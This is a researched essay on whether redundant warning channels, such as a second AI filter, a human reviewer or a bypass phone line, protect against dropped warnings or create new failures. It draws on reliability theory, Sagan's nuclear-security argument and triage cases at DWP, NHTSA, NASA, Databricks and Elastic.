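# Whether redundant warning channels protect against filtering or create new failures

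## How warnings are filtered and what a redundant channel is

Hospitals, regulators, benefit offices and computer security teams receive more messages than their staff can read carefully. A few are warnings, such as a nurse's report that a pump delivers the wrong dose or a benefit claimant's message that she is thinking of suicide. Someone has to decide which messages go to the people who can act on them, and organizations increasingly give that job to an AI system. A redundant channel is another path by which the same warning can get through if the first fails. It may be a second reporting line, a second human reader or a second AI system.

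Suppose a hospital group receives 10,000 messages a week, including incident reports from staff, complaints from patients and notices from equipment suppliers. Ten are real warnings, meaning that patients will be harmed unless the group's safety team acts. The team cannot read them all, so an AI system reads them and passes on the ones that look serious. A triage layer is any person or system that decides which incoming messages to pass on, rank low or drop. A channel is the whole path a message takes, in this case from the sender through the AI system to the safety team.

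The hospital group's AI system misses 10% of real warnings, meaning it fails to pass them on. In an average week it passes on nine and misses one, which comes to about 52 misses a year. It can also raise a false alarm by passing on a message as a warning when nothing is wrong. If it does this with 1% of the week's 9,990 ordinary messages, which is fairly strict filtering, the team still gets about 100 false alarms a week alongside the nine real warnings. Only about one in twelve of the messages the team opens is then a real warning.

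The safety team sees every false alarm and can complain about it, but nobody sees the warnings that the system drops. To the team, a week with a dropped warning looks exactly like a week in which there was one fewer warning to send.

### Triage in practice

These proportions are plausible. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) filters the messages that claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, send to their case managers. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from October 2025, describes how the filter works. The program searches each message for certain words and phrases, gives each one a weight, and calculates the probability that the message is urgent. Messages above a set threshold appear in red on the case manager's screen. The method is logistic regression, which is much older and simpler than a language model, and it runs on around 2 million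 messages a month. In 2024 it flagged 79.7% of the urgent messages and missed about one in five. Only 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent, so there were between five and six false alarms for every real one.

The model may miss more urgent messages than the one-in-five figure suggests. DWP trained it on flags that specialist staff had set by hand under the previous process, and those staff had flagged only messages containing certain key words. DWP acknowledges that an urgent message without those words could therefore enter the training data as an ordinary one. If DWP also used flags of that kind to count the urgent messages of 2024, the recorded misses leave out warnings that lacked the key words.

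A miss at DWP mostly causes a delay, though, because case managers still routinely read and answer unflagged messages and can add a flag themselves. Some filters are stricter. FedScoop quoted a 2023 Justice Department inventory describing an FBI tool that scores calls and electronic tips by how likely they are to contain a useful lead. The FBI also uses the tool to score social media posts, and only posts above a threshold go forward for review.

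Even a tool that makes no decisions can affect which warnings people see in time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AI Transparency Statement*, updated by the Australian complaints body in April 2026, describes an AI tool that writes short summaries of complaints. Staff use the summaries to find the most urgent complaints, and only people decide what to do about them. But if a summary left out the one alarming sentence, staff could still put that complaint at the bottom of the queue.

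The English health service's main recording system receives about 3 million patient safety records a year, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. A national team of clinicians reviews around 32,000, roughly one for every hundred received, according to NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance*. The team selects many of these by the level of harm recorded, especially death or severe harm. It also reads letters in which coroners call for action to prevent further deaths, and these letters are a redundant channel. If a hospital records a dangerous fault as "low harm" and the team never opens the record, a coroner's letter can still alert the team to the fault, but only after someone has died from it.

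### What a second layer promises

Redundancy means having more than one channel able to do the same job. The hospital group could give all 10,000 messages to a second AI system, which also misses 10% of real warnings, and let a message through if either system flags it. The group then loses a warning only when both systems miss it. The share of real warnings that every channel misses is the joint miss rate, and for two layers it is a product:

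joint miss rate = (share of warnings the first layer misses) × (share of those misses that the second layer misses too)

The two layers are statistically independent if a miss by one doesn't change the probability of a miss by the other. The second system then misses 10% of the warnings that the first one dropped, the same share as it misses overall, so the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. The hospital group loses one warning every ten weeks instead of one every week. A third independent layer would bring the rate down to 0.1%, or about one lost warning in two years. Adding independent layers can therefore greatly reduce the number of lost warnings without improving any single layer.

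How much the second system helps depends on the second factor in that product, the share of the first system's missed warnings that the second also misses. If the second system misses half of them, the joint miss rate is 5%. If it misses all of them, the joint rate is 10% and the second system has recovered nothing, even though its own score is unchanged. The hospital group can't find out which situation it is in by testing each system separately. It needs to know how the second system performs on the warnings that the first one missed. How far AI systems share their errors is one of the points in dispute.

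Two warning layers can share a blind spot. A second model that learned from DWP's hand-set flags would probably inherit their weakness on messages without the key words, whatever its design. Human reviewers can also share a gap in knowledge. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examined how the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), overlooked a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars. The switch could shut off the engine and disable the air bags, and the audit links more than 110 deaths to it. In June 2007 the company gave NHTSA a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible reason why air bags had failed to open in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA staff members reviewed the report, but neither noted the link. Officials told the auditors that they had been unsure at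 the time under what conditions the air bags were supposed to open. If both reviewers shared that uncertainty, the second review reduced the risk of missing the link by much less than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest.

Two readers can also lose their independence when one sees the other's answer. At the software company Elastic, AI agents write a verdict on each security case before an analyst closes it. Elastic reported in August 2026 that the verdicts matched the analysts' closing decisions 92% of the time, up from 60%. But the analysts can read the verdict before they decide, and a single button now closes the case and records the AI as correct, so some of that agreement may be deference. The figure does not measure how often analysts working without the verdict would have caught the agents' mistakes.

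Redundant channels are diverse when they differ in design, evidence or purpose. For the hospital group, a second language model reading the same 10,000 messages adds redundancy but little diversity. A pharmacist who watches for sudden jumps in antidote orders adds more diversity, because a badly worded incident report doesn't affect those orders.

### Where the second layer stands

The multiplication also assumes that the second layer receives the warnings the first one missed, which depends on where the organization puts the second layer.

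A later layer of review receives only what the first layer passes on. If the hospital group hires a nurse to check the AI system's output, she opens 109 messages a week, nine of them real warnings. She can clear away many of the 100 false alarms, but she cannot recover the tenth real warning, which never reaches her. If she wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones, she adds 0.9 misses a week to the one the group already had. NHTSA's defects office worked this way when the auditors visited. It received roughly 330 consumer complaints a day, and its screeners set aside about 90% of them and forwarded the rest for additional review. However careful that review was, it covered only about 33 complaints a day and could not recover any warnings among the other 300. Care mattered most in the initial screening, which the DOT Office of Inspector General judged not thorough.

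A second layer that works alongside the first can check every message, not only those the first passes on. DWP uses this arrangement for its paper post. Its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, published in November 2025, describes a language model that reads about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day. The model produces a daily list of people who may need urgent help, each labelled with a theme such as suicide or domestic abuse. Normal casework on the letters continues, so a person still reads any letter the model misses. It is harder to tell how much the scanner adds. Before launch, its developers tested it on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed, and DWP gives no miss rate for it in use. The FBI has a similar check, but there a person reviews the tips first. An FBI official quoted in The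 Washington Times (2024) said that language-processing models then review the tips as well, however the person flagged them.

The last place to put the second layer is over the discard pile, where it receives only what the first layer dropped. In the hospital group, that pile holds 9,891 messages a week and one real warning. Because the pile is 99% of the mail, checking it takes almost as much reading as checking everything. Few people could keep up a search for one message in nearly ten thousand, so the job suits a machine.

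*Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks* (Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino) describes a case of this kind at the data company Databricks. Its security analysts had concentrated on high- and medium-severity alerts and left many low-severity ones unreviewed. The company first tried using an AI model to review the low-severity alerts, but this failed because the model flagged half of them for an analyst. The team then built 17 agents, each assigned to one source of alerts and given access to that source's history. The agents reviewed more than 18,000 low-severity alerts and escalated 3.2% of them, just under 600. These were roughly ten times as likely to be real as the high- and medium-severity alerts, so the neglected alerts did include real threats.

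Fixed rules close between 30% and 95% of the alerts, depending on the source, before any language model reads them, so some alerts that had already been discarded are discarded again. It is not known what the agents missed among the discarded alerts, and when Shapton and colleagues wrote, a planned review by analysts of the alerts the agents had not escalated had not yet begun.

### How the layers' answers combine

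When two or more layers read the same message, the organization needs a rule for disagreements. Under an any-channel rule, the message goes through if at least one layer flags it, which reduces misses. Under an all-channel rule, it goes through only if every layer flags it, which reduces false alarms. A majority rule needs three or more layers and lets a message through if more than half of them flag it. It can reduce both errors if each layer is right more often than wrong on both warnings and ordinary messages.

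With the hospital group's figures, and with layers that are independent in both kinds of error, the weekly averages are:

| Arrangement | Real warnings lost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.0 | 100 |
| Two layers, any-channel rule | 0.1 | 199 |
| Two layers, all-channel rule | 1.9 | 1 |
| Three layers, majority rule | 0.28 | 3 |

Under the all-channel rule, both layers must catch a warning. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so 19% of warnings are lost. The same share is lost when the nurse checks the AI system's output. A second layer that reviews only what the first passes on works as an all-channel rule, even if nobody chose that rule, while one that reviews what the first discards works as an any-channel rule. Under the majority rule, the group loses a warning when at least two of its three layers miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

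The majority rule's good results in this table depend on the three layers being independent in both their misses and their false alarms. Instead of adding a second layer under the any-channel rule, an organization willing to accept twice as many false alarms could lower the threshold on a filter like DWP's and catch more warnings with the one layer it already has. On these grounds, a second layer is worth adding only if it recovers more misses than the lower threshold would, for the same number of false alarms.

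One answer to the hospital group's weekly miss is to add channels until the joint miss rate is negligible. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents and near-accidents with nuclear weapons, argued that added safeguards can cause failures. If so, the group may be safer with fewer channels. A third view is that the number of channels matters much less than the kind, and that another channel helps only to the extent that it differs from the existing ones.

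## The case for parallel channels

The argument for adding channels began with a problem in computing, and political scientists later applied it to government agencies. It came to include the claims that an extra channel catches warnings the first one misses, and that an organization with only one channel has no way of learning which warnings it misses.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

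The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how a computer or a nervous system could work when its components keep misfiring. His 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), treated error as an essential part of a machine's operation, as important to the design as its logic.

His simplest construction feeds the same information to three identical machines and accepts the answer that at least two of them give. Something has to count the votes, and von Neumann assumed that the vote counter sometimes fails too. If each machine errs with probability η and the counter with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the combined machine errs with probability

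ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three machines are wrong. If each machine errs 10% of the time and the counter is perfect, the overall error rate is 2.8%, the same as for the hospital group's three layers under a majority rule. The rate rises to 3.7% if the counter errs 1% of the time, and to just over 10% if it errs 8% of the time, at which point the two extra machines provide no benefit. If the counter fails more than one time in six, triplication never helps. In the hospital group, the counter is whatever compares the layers' answers and routes the message, so an error-prone routing step could cancel the benefit of three accurate layers.

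Von Neumann's more ambitious scheme replaced every wire in a machine with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, one of 2,000 in about 0.3%, and one of 3,000 in less than 0.04%. Each extra thousand lines cuts the failures roughly tenfold. But a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, which von Neumann thought impractical with the technology of his day.

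All of this requires the parts to fail independently. If their errors may coincide, von Neumann could guarantee only that the three machines' error rate would not exceed ε + 3η, a bound higher than the error rate of one machine. He therefore shuffled the lines between stages so that lines split from a single source would not vote together. He also conceded that it was unrealistic to assume each part's chance of failure stays constant regardless of its inputs and history.

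That concession matters for AI filters. A vacuum tube misfires at random moments, when its twin is probably working, but identical copies of a language model will probably misread the same oddly phrased message. Three copies of the hospital group's system would therefore not bring its misses down to 2.8%. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* points out that no amount of redundancy can push the total failure rate below the rate of failures with a common cause. If 2% of real warnings arrive in a language that none of the systems can read, the group will miss at least 2% however many such systems it adds.

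### Landau's defence of overlap

Martin Landau, a political scientist, applied the idea to public administration in his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The paper opens with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot later told Landau that he had compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Overlap saved the flight, since parts with other jobs could also do some of the rudder's work. Duplication would have meant carrying a spare rudder. Landau credited redundancy with making airliners adaptable as well as reliable. Overlap can help with a failure that nobody foresaw, because it doesn't require a backup built for that particular failure.

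Landau's opponents were administrative reformers who wanted one agency for each task and no duplication. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes his description of their ideal as an organization of precisely connected units that is "therefore, perfectly reliable". Such an organization works only if every unit does. In the post's example, a process has 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time and has no backup, so the whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Landau admitted that complete safety might cost too much, but he took comfort from von Neumann's result that reliability grows geometrically while the number of parts grows arithmetically.

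Landau's other argument, which is more relevant to warnings, is that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" cannot detect error. He thought of every plan as an experiment, and an experiment needs a control. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, which reprints Landau's passage, gives rocket launches as an example. Until SpaceX built its own rocket, the US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million on average for a launch and had no way of knowing that one could cost less than $100 million.

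The hospital group is in the same position with its single AI system. If it adds a second system that makes its mistakes independently, the two will disagree on about 200 messages in an average week, and roughly two of those will be real warnings, one missed by each system. Somebody has to open all 200 messages to find them. But the group will then have examples of what its first system overlooks, which it didn't have with one system, and it can look for a pattern in them and repair the fault.

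Landau required that the competing strategies run "both simultaneously and separately". Comparing two strategies reveals little if one borrows from the other. For message filters, this rules out showing a second reader the first reader's verdict, as Elastic does with its analysts, and training a second model on the first model's flags.

### When transit agencies overlapped

Landau's case was mostly theoretical, and Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, set out to test it on city transport in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980). He expected agencies with overlapping services to keep passengers moving when one of them broke down, and examined this idea in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, D.C. He also expected agencies with overlapping planning duties to search harder for alternatives, and examined that in Minneapolis–St. Paul, where several organizations competed to plan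 the region's transit.

In the Bay Area, a bus agency and a separate rail district served overlapping routes. Two long strikes disrupted the buses, while mechanical faults and labour disputes disrupted the trains. The two organizations were almost completely independent, about as close to von Neumann's assumption as two public agencies are likely to come. Trouble in one did not spread to the other, so the combined system was more reliable than either part.

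Washington's transit system ran more reliably than Bendor expected, even though it had put buses and trains under one authority, which by Landau's reasoning should have worked badly. Bendor attributed this largely to the system's conservative technical design, so a single well-built channel can evidently do better than the theory suggests. But the merger also did harm, because managers gave the ageing bus system too little support and attention. The same could easily happen to a telephone line or a paper form once an organization has bought an AI system to handle its reports.

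Two or three cities can't settle the matter, since they differ in many ways besides their organization charts. The Bay Area faced a harsher test in October 1989, when the Loma Prieta earthquake closed the Bay Bridge. Access Magazine's *Redundancy* recounts how drivers switched to other bridges and many commuters took the rail tunnel that runs under the bay alongside the bridge, which had a great deal of unused capacity. Before the earthquake, a planner looking for savings might have called that capacity waste. The tunnel could serve as a backup only because it survived the same earthquake that damaged the bridge.

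### The two errors at NASA

According to *The Robust Federation* (2008), a book on the design of federal systems, the remedy would be to "add safeguards" if missed warnings were the only worry. But safeguards can also raise false alarms. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the disaster.

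For a shuttle launch, a type I error is launching an unsafe shuttle, and a type II error is holding back a safe one. The units that decide are in series if all must approve the launch, and in parallel if any one can approve it. If two independent units each err 10% of the time in either direction, then in series they let through 1% of unsafe launches and block 19% of safe ones. In parallel, the two figures are reversed. Rearranging the same units can therefore reduce one error only by increasing the other.

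Any-channel and all-channel rules are easy to confuse when the subject is warnings. If everyone must approve a launch, anyone can stop it, so approvals in series amount to an any-channel rule for objections. But an objection that must pass through several managers to reach the decision-maker faces an all-channel rule, because any of those managers can stop it.

In January 1986, several levels of NASA management had to approve each launch on paper, but warnings had only one path to the top. The night before Challenger flew, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold might keep the rubber seals in the booster joints from sealing. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. A seal failed the next morning and seven people died. The presidential commission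 that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the original recommendation or that engineers still objected. The objection had stopped at a lower level of management.

The commission also criticized NASA for having cut its safety and quality staff at Marshall and at headquarters. In Heimann's scheme, such a cut removes a unit from the series, which saves money and speeds up launches but makes a type I error more likely. After the accident, NASA set up a headquarters safety office that reported directly to the agency's head. This strengthened the series, but a longer series also delays more safe launches.

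In 1987 NASA also opened a confidential reporting system that let employees raise a hazard without going through their own managers. This second change is more relevant to engineers in the position of those at Thiokol, because another office with a veto can't act on an objection that never reaches it.

### Aircraft carriers and control rooms

While Landau's successors were studying failures, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how some organizations do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations, and their best-known examples were US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

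*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how an aircraft carrier's crew brings planes aboard. Almost everyone involved is constantly talking and confirming over several channels at once. It sounds like chatter to an outsider, but experienced crew members listen for anything that doesn't fit and react almost immediately. Even the most junior person on deck can halt flight operations without asking a superior, and has a duty to do so when there is danger. Air traffic control has a less formal version, in which colleagues gather behind a controller's radar screen as extra pairs of eyes when the sector gets busy.

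The Berkeley group counted this overlap among the reasons for the good safety records and saw efficiency drives as a threat to it. Their evidence is weaker than their vivid descriptions suggest. They chose the organizations for their good records, so they could not show that accident-prone organizations have less overlap. Carrier crews also train relentlessly and know one another's jobs, which may contribute as much to safety as the number of people listening. A flight deck has little in common with a second inbox that someone checks once a week, so the findings may not apply to such a channel.

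### The charge of waste

An obvious objection to parallel channels is their expense. In early 2011 the US Government Accountability Office counted 82 federal programs to ensure teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. Doran cites these figures in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* alongside the long-standing academic view that governments should minimize duplication. An organization with a fixed budget pays for the second unit with money that could have improved the first. Outsiders can bear some of the cost too. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, link redundant bureaucracy in China to higher compliance costs for contractors in public-private partnerships. A nurse who has to enter the same incident in three systems might well enter it in only one.

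Part of the reply is that critics and defenders often mean different things by redundancy. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, sort military duplication by whether the units are identical and by whether the organization uses everything they produce or only the best result. If the hospital group hires a second reader and gives each reader half the messages, it gains what Blanken and Lepore call expanded capacity, but each message is still read only once. A backup is worth having where one success is enough. In a military communications network, for example, an order needs only one surviving path. Warning channels are similar, because the safety team needs to hear about the faulty pump only once.

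Blanken and Lepore do not excuse all duplication on these grounds. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, the Thor and the Jupiter, which one general thought "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore attribute this duplication to the services' desire to expand. By Landau's argument, having both missiles would at least let the government compare them, but two nearly identical designs give poor protection against a flaw in the design.

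According to Doran, legal scholars argue that duplication can be justified when the stakes are high and the risks of failure are independent. An airliner that can fly on one engine carries two or more, and a country might likewise fight poverty with both food stamps and a tax credit for low earners. Doran himself argues that the overlap among programs is largely an accident, because congressional committees have overlapping jurisdictions and each gains by creating its own programs. If he is right, the existence of a second channel is not evidence that anyone designed it to catch what the first one misses.

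Doran prefers a reform that would encourage rival designs for a program but discourage rival programs once one is running. That doesn't suit warnings, though it may be sensible for job training. Competition between designs might give the hospital group a filter that misses 5% of warnings instead of 10%, but only a second channel in daily operation could catch any of the remaining 5%. The second channel is also likely to be cheap if it is software. Most of the cost would be staff time spent on extra false alarms, about 99 a week for the hospital group.

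### When agents choose their effort

People, unlike vacuum tubes, may work less hard when others are doing the same job. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models this as a game in which a principal, such as a legislature or a hospital board, decides how many agents will handle a task. The agents choose what policy to pursue or how much effort to make, and their policy preferences may be opposed to the principal's.

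Redundancy can help the principal when the agents want something different from what she wants. It helps less if even one agent has preferences close to hers. That agent already has its own reasons to do the job, and adding others gives each agent some reason to leave the work to the rest, so several agents may achieve less than one would have alone. Models of free-riding among checkers start from the same problem. Ting also found that the principal may not need redundancy if she can take the task away from an agent.

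Applied to warnings, the model most clearly supports a second channel where the gatekeeper would prefer the warning to disappear, as when a surgical department screens complaints about its own surgeons. The case is weaker for a conscientious triage nurse, because giving her a partner could lead both of them to read less carefully. Adding a second AI filter does not make the first work less thoroughly, although the staff who maintain the filters might become less careful.

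The power to take away the task is probably worth less here than in Ting's model. A hospital board can't dismiss a gatekeeper for dropping warnings unless it finds out, and it would need a second channel to find out.

### Getting around a sole gatekeeper

Landau's point about undetectable error applies especially to a filter that every message must pass through. Suppose the hospital group's AI system gives low scores to reports in clumsy English, and so drops more warnings from nurses who trained abroad. The safety team opens only the messages the system passes on, and finds them well written and often serious. If the group then retrains the system on the warnings the team confirmed, the system will learn that clumsy reports are hardly ever real. The hand-set flags behind DWP's model could have a similar effect.

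Nothing inside that loop would reveal the bias. The team could read a random sample of the discarded messages, but with one real warning among 9,891, a sample of 100 a week would turn up a warning about once in two years. A nurse who reported a faulty pump and sees it still in use the next morning is much better placed to notice the mistake, because she knows which message went unanswered. She can also phone, if there is a number to call.

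The call has to bypass the AI system and reach someone with the authority to withdraw the pump. If the person who answers types her words into the standard incident form, those words go through the same filter, and the hospital group still has only one channel.

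## Sagan's case that redundancy can backfire

A telephone line that bypasses the AI system would give the hospital group a real second channel. If Scott Sagan's argument carries over from nuclear security to warnings, the group could still become less safe, because a new part can damage the existing ones or change how people behave around them.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts testifying to Congress called for more guards and patrols at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. He described three ways this could happen: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

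### Perrow's normal accidents

Sagan's argument builds on a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984. Perrow held that some systems will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in unplanned ways, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

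In Perrow's everyday example, a person with a job interview locks the car keys in the apartment. A friend has the spare key, the neighbour's car has broken down and the bus drivers aren't working because of a labour dispute. That leaves a taxi, but none are free because everyone who normally takes the bus wants one too. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but the taxi was not an independent backup for the bus.

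Backups also add parts, which creates more possible interactions. At the Fermi nuclear reactor, an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core. According to Downer's study of redundancy in aviation, *When Failure is an Option* (2009), Perrow thought the space shuttle had so many backups that even its designers could not fully predict its behaviour.

The Berkeley researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson, counting overlap among the reasons for aircraft carriers' good safety record. Sagan compared the two schools in a 1993 book on American nuclear weapons, where he found that false indications from safety devices and backup systems had brought the country close to nuclear war. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) fault both schools for confusing reliability with safety. The distinction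 applies to filters too, since a filter can reliably do what its designers specified and still drop a warning they hadn't thought of.

### The engine that explodes

Sagan's common-mode error occurs when an added part causes all the others to fail. In his example, an extra engine on a jumbo jet can keep the plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the others. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumes for illustration that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way.

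Suppose also that each engine fails on one flight in ten and that one working engine is enough to fly. The plane crashes if any engine fails catastrophically or if all of them fail in the ordinary way. The risk is then 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three, so a plane with three engines is more dangerous than a plane with one. A second engine reduces the risk as long as fewer than half of failures are catastrophic, however often engines fail.

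Downer gives a milder case in which only one failure in ten is catastrophic, and four engines are still more dangerous than two. Boeing reached a similar conclusion about its 777, using realistic failure rates, and gave the plane two engines. When engines are very reliable, the chance that two will both stop on one flight is already tiny, so a third adds little protection but could itself explode.

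Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, replied that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls. Yellman distinguished between failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a common external cause. Aviation has had both kinds. In 1989 a failure spread when the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems. The wing engines still gave ample thrust, but the crew lost normal control of the aircraft. In 1982 an external cause, volcanic ash, stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The crew restarted them after the plane glided out of the cloud.

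The ash would probably have stopped two engines as surely as four, so the extra engines were useless against it. But they did no harm, whereas the DC-10's third engine did. The table shows how much this difference matters when each engine fails on 10% of flights and a tenth of those failures involve all the engines.

| Engines | Risk of a crash if one engine can destroy the rest | Risk of a crash if an outside event can stop them all |
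|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 1.0% |

In the right-hand column, the outside event happens on 1% of flights however many engines the plane has, so extra engines lower the risk towards 1% but no further. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* gives one in ten as a typical share of failures that have a common cause, and advises that more than two or three identical units usually add little. In the left-hand column, each engine has its own 1% chance of destroying the plane, so the risk eventually rises as engines are added.

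In *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) also disputed the claim that redundancy backfires through common causes. They found that the value of redundancy depends on how prevalent those causes are, how many backups already exist and what another would cost. They argued that engineers would do better to look for common causes and reduce them than to deride redundancy in general.

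### The guard who is an infiltrator

An infiltrator among the guards is the equivalent of the exploding engine. If one recruit in a hundred would help an attacker, the chance that a force includes at least one such person is about 10% with ten guards and 18% with twenty. Insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, an article from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford. But that finding doesn't show whether larger guard forces suffer more thefts.

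Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that a larger force is more likely to contain a traitor but argued that the traitor can do less damage. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the plant is in serious trouble. With twenty guards, one traitor should make little difference. A larger force can also post guards in pairs, so nobody is alone with anything critical. People who handle nuclear weapons already work under a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule. An infiltrator is like the exploding engine only if he can disable his colleagues.

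### The shirking curve

The second mechanism, social shirking, resembles the free-riding in Ting's model. A guard who knows that a colleague is also watching the fence may watch it less closely. Sagan described a "translation problem" in applying engineers' theory of redundancy in machines to organizations. He thought technical work on reliability rarely examined shirking because the components it studies are usually inanimate.

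NASA's Genesis spacecraft may be an example. It crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspected that the error got through partly because there were so many reviewers, and claimed that fewer would have had a better chance of catching it. That is only a guess, because 100 careful reviewers could also miss an error that didn't show up in the drawings or tests.

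Sagan illustrated shirking with a curve. One guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points from the effectiveness of everyone in the force. If each of *n* guards is effective with probability *e*, and one effective guard is enough, the force succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e = 0.75 − 0.15(n − 1)

Two guards are each 60% effective and together reach 84%. With five guards, each is only 15% effective and together they reach 56%, which is worse than one guard alone. With six, each guard's effectiveness is zero.

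Bunn showed how much this depends on subtracting a fixed 15 points. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, a force of five reaches about 92%. He also tried a multiplier of 0.95, and a curve on which a lone guard is only 10% effective but each addition makes everyone 1.2 times as effective, up to ten guards. The effectiveness of the whole force on each assumption is:

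| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

The second curve declines slowly after its peak and is still at about 70% with fifteen guards, where Bunn's chart ends. Bunn thought a multiplier more plausible than a subtraction because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, so people with experience evidently don't believe effectiveness collapses at six guards. This is fairly weak evidence, since those people could be wrong, but it counts against the most extreme version of the curve.

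There were no public data on the true curve, and Bunn expected it to vary between facilities and cultures. He proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged with equipment like that used in laser tag. But guards know when a test is under way and are probably least likely to shirk then. The computer program commonly used to plan guard forces drew on records of past small-unit battles and did not explicitly model shirking, so adding guards always improved the simulated outcome.

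Bunn gave reasons why guards might become more effective as their number grows. At some American plants, guards said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues to have a chance of winning, they would be much more likely to stay and fight. Bunn also added to Sagan's list of dangers. A plant that expands its guard force in a hurry may make existing guards work longer hours, check recruits less carefully or hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all three had happened at some plants after regulators ordered tighter security in response to the 2001 attacks. Each of these makes existing or new guards worse, even if nobody shirks.

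Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when shirking outweighs the benefit of another checker. In Cheng's model, each member of a team chooses how carefully to look for errors. Care takes effort, but everyone suffers a penalty if an error gets past the whole team. Each person always becomes less careful as the team grows. Whether the team gets worse depends on how quickly the effort required rises as a person's miss rate falls. If it rises steeply, being slightly less careful saves a person a lot of effort and they have no reason to relax further, so a larger team still misses less.

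In the borderline case, where a larger team does neither better nor worse, each halving of one's miss rate takes the same amount of effort. Someone who would miss 10% of errors when working alone then misses about 32% as one of two checkers and 46% as one of three. The team still misses 10%, so an organization that adds two checkers pays for them and gains nothing. For a larger team to do worse, people must relax even more than this. The model assumes that people weigh their own effort against the benefit to themselves, and whether they really relax that much is a separate question for experiments.

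### Overcompensation

A safeguard that works as designed can also encourage people to take more risk, which can cancel the safety it adds. Sagan called this overcompensation. Drivers may go faster in a safer car, and he cited research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles had increased poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

Sagan's main example is the launch of Challenger. The booster joint that failed had two rubber O-rings, the second meant to seal the joint if the first leaked. Thiokol's engineers worried that the first ring would respond too slowly in the cold. The company's four senior managers dropped their support for a delay when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. A Marshall official later recalled that "we had faith in the secondary", but the same cold had stiffened both rings.

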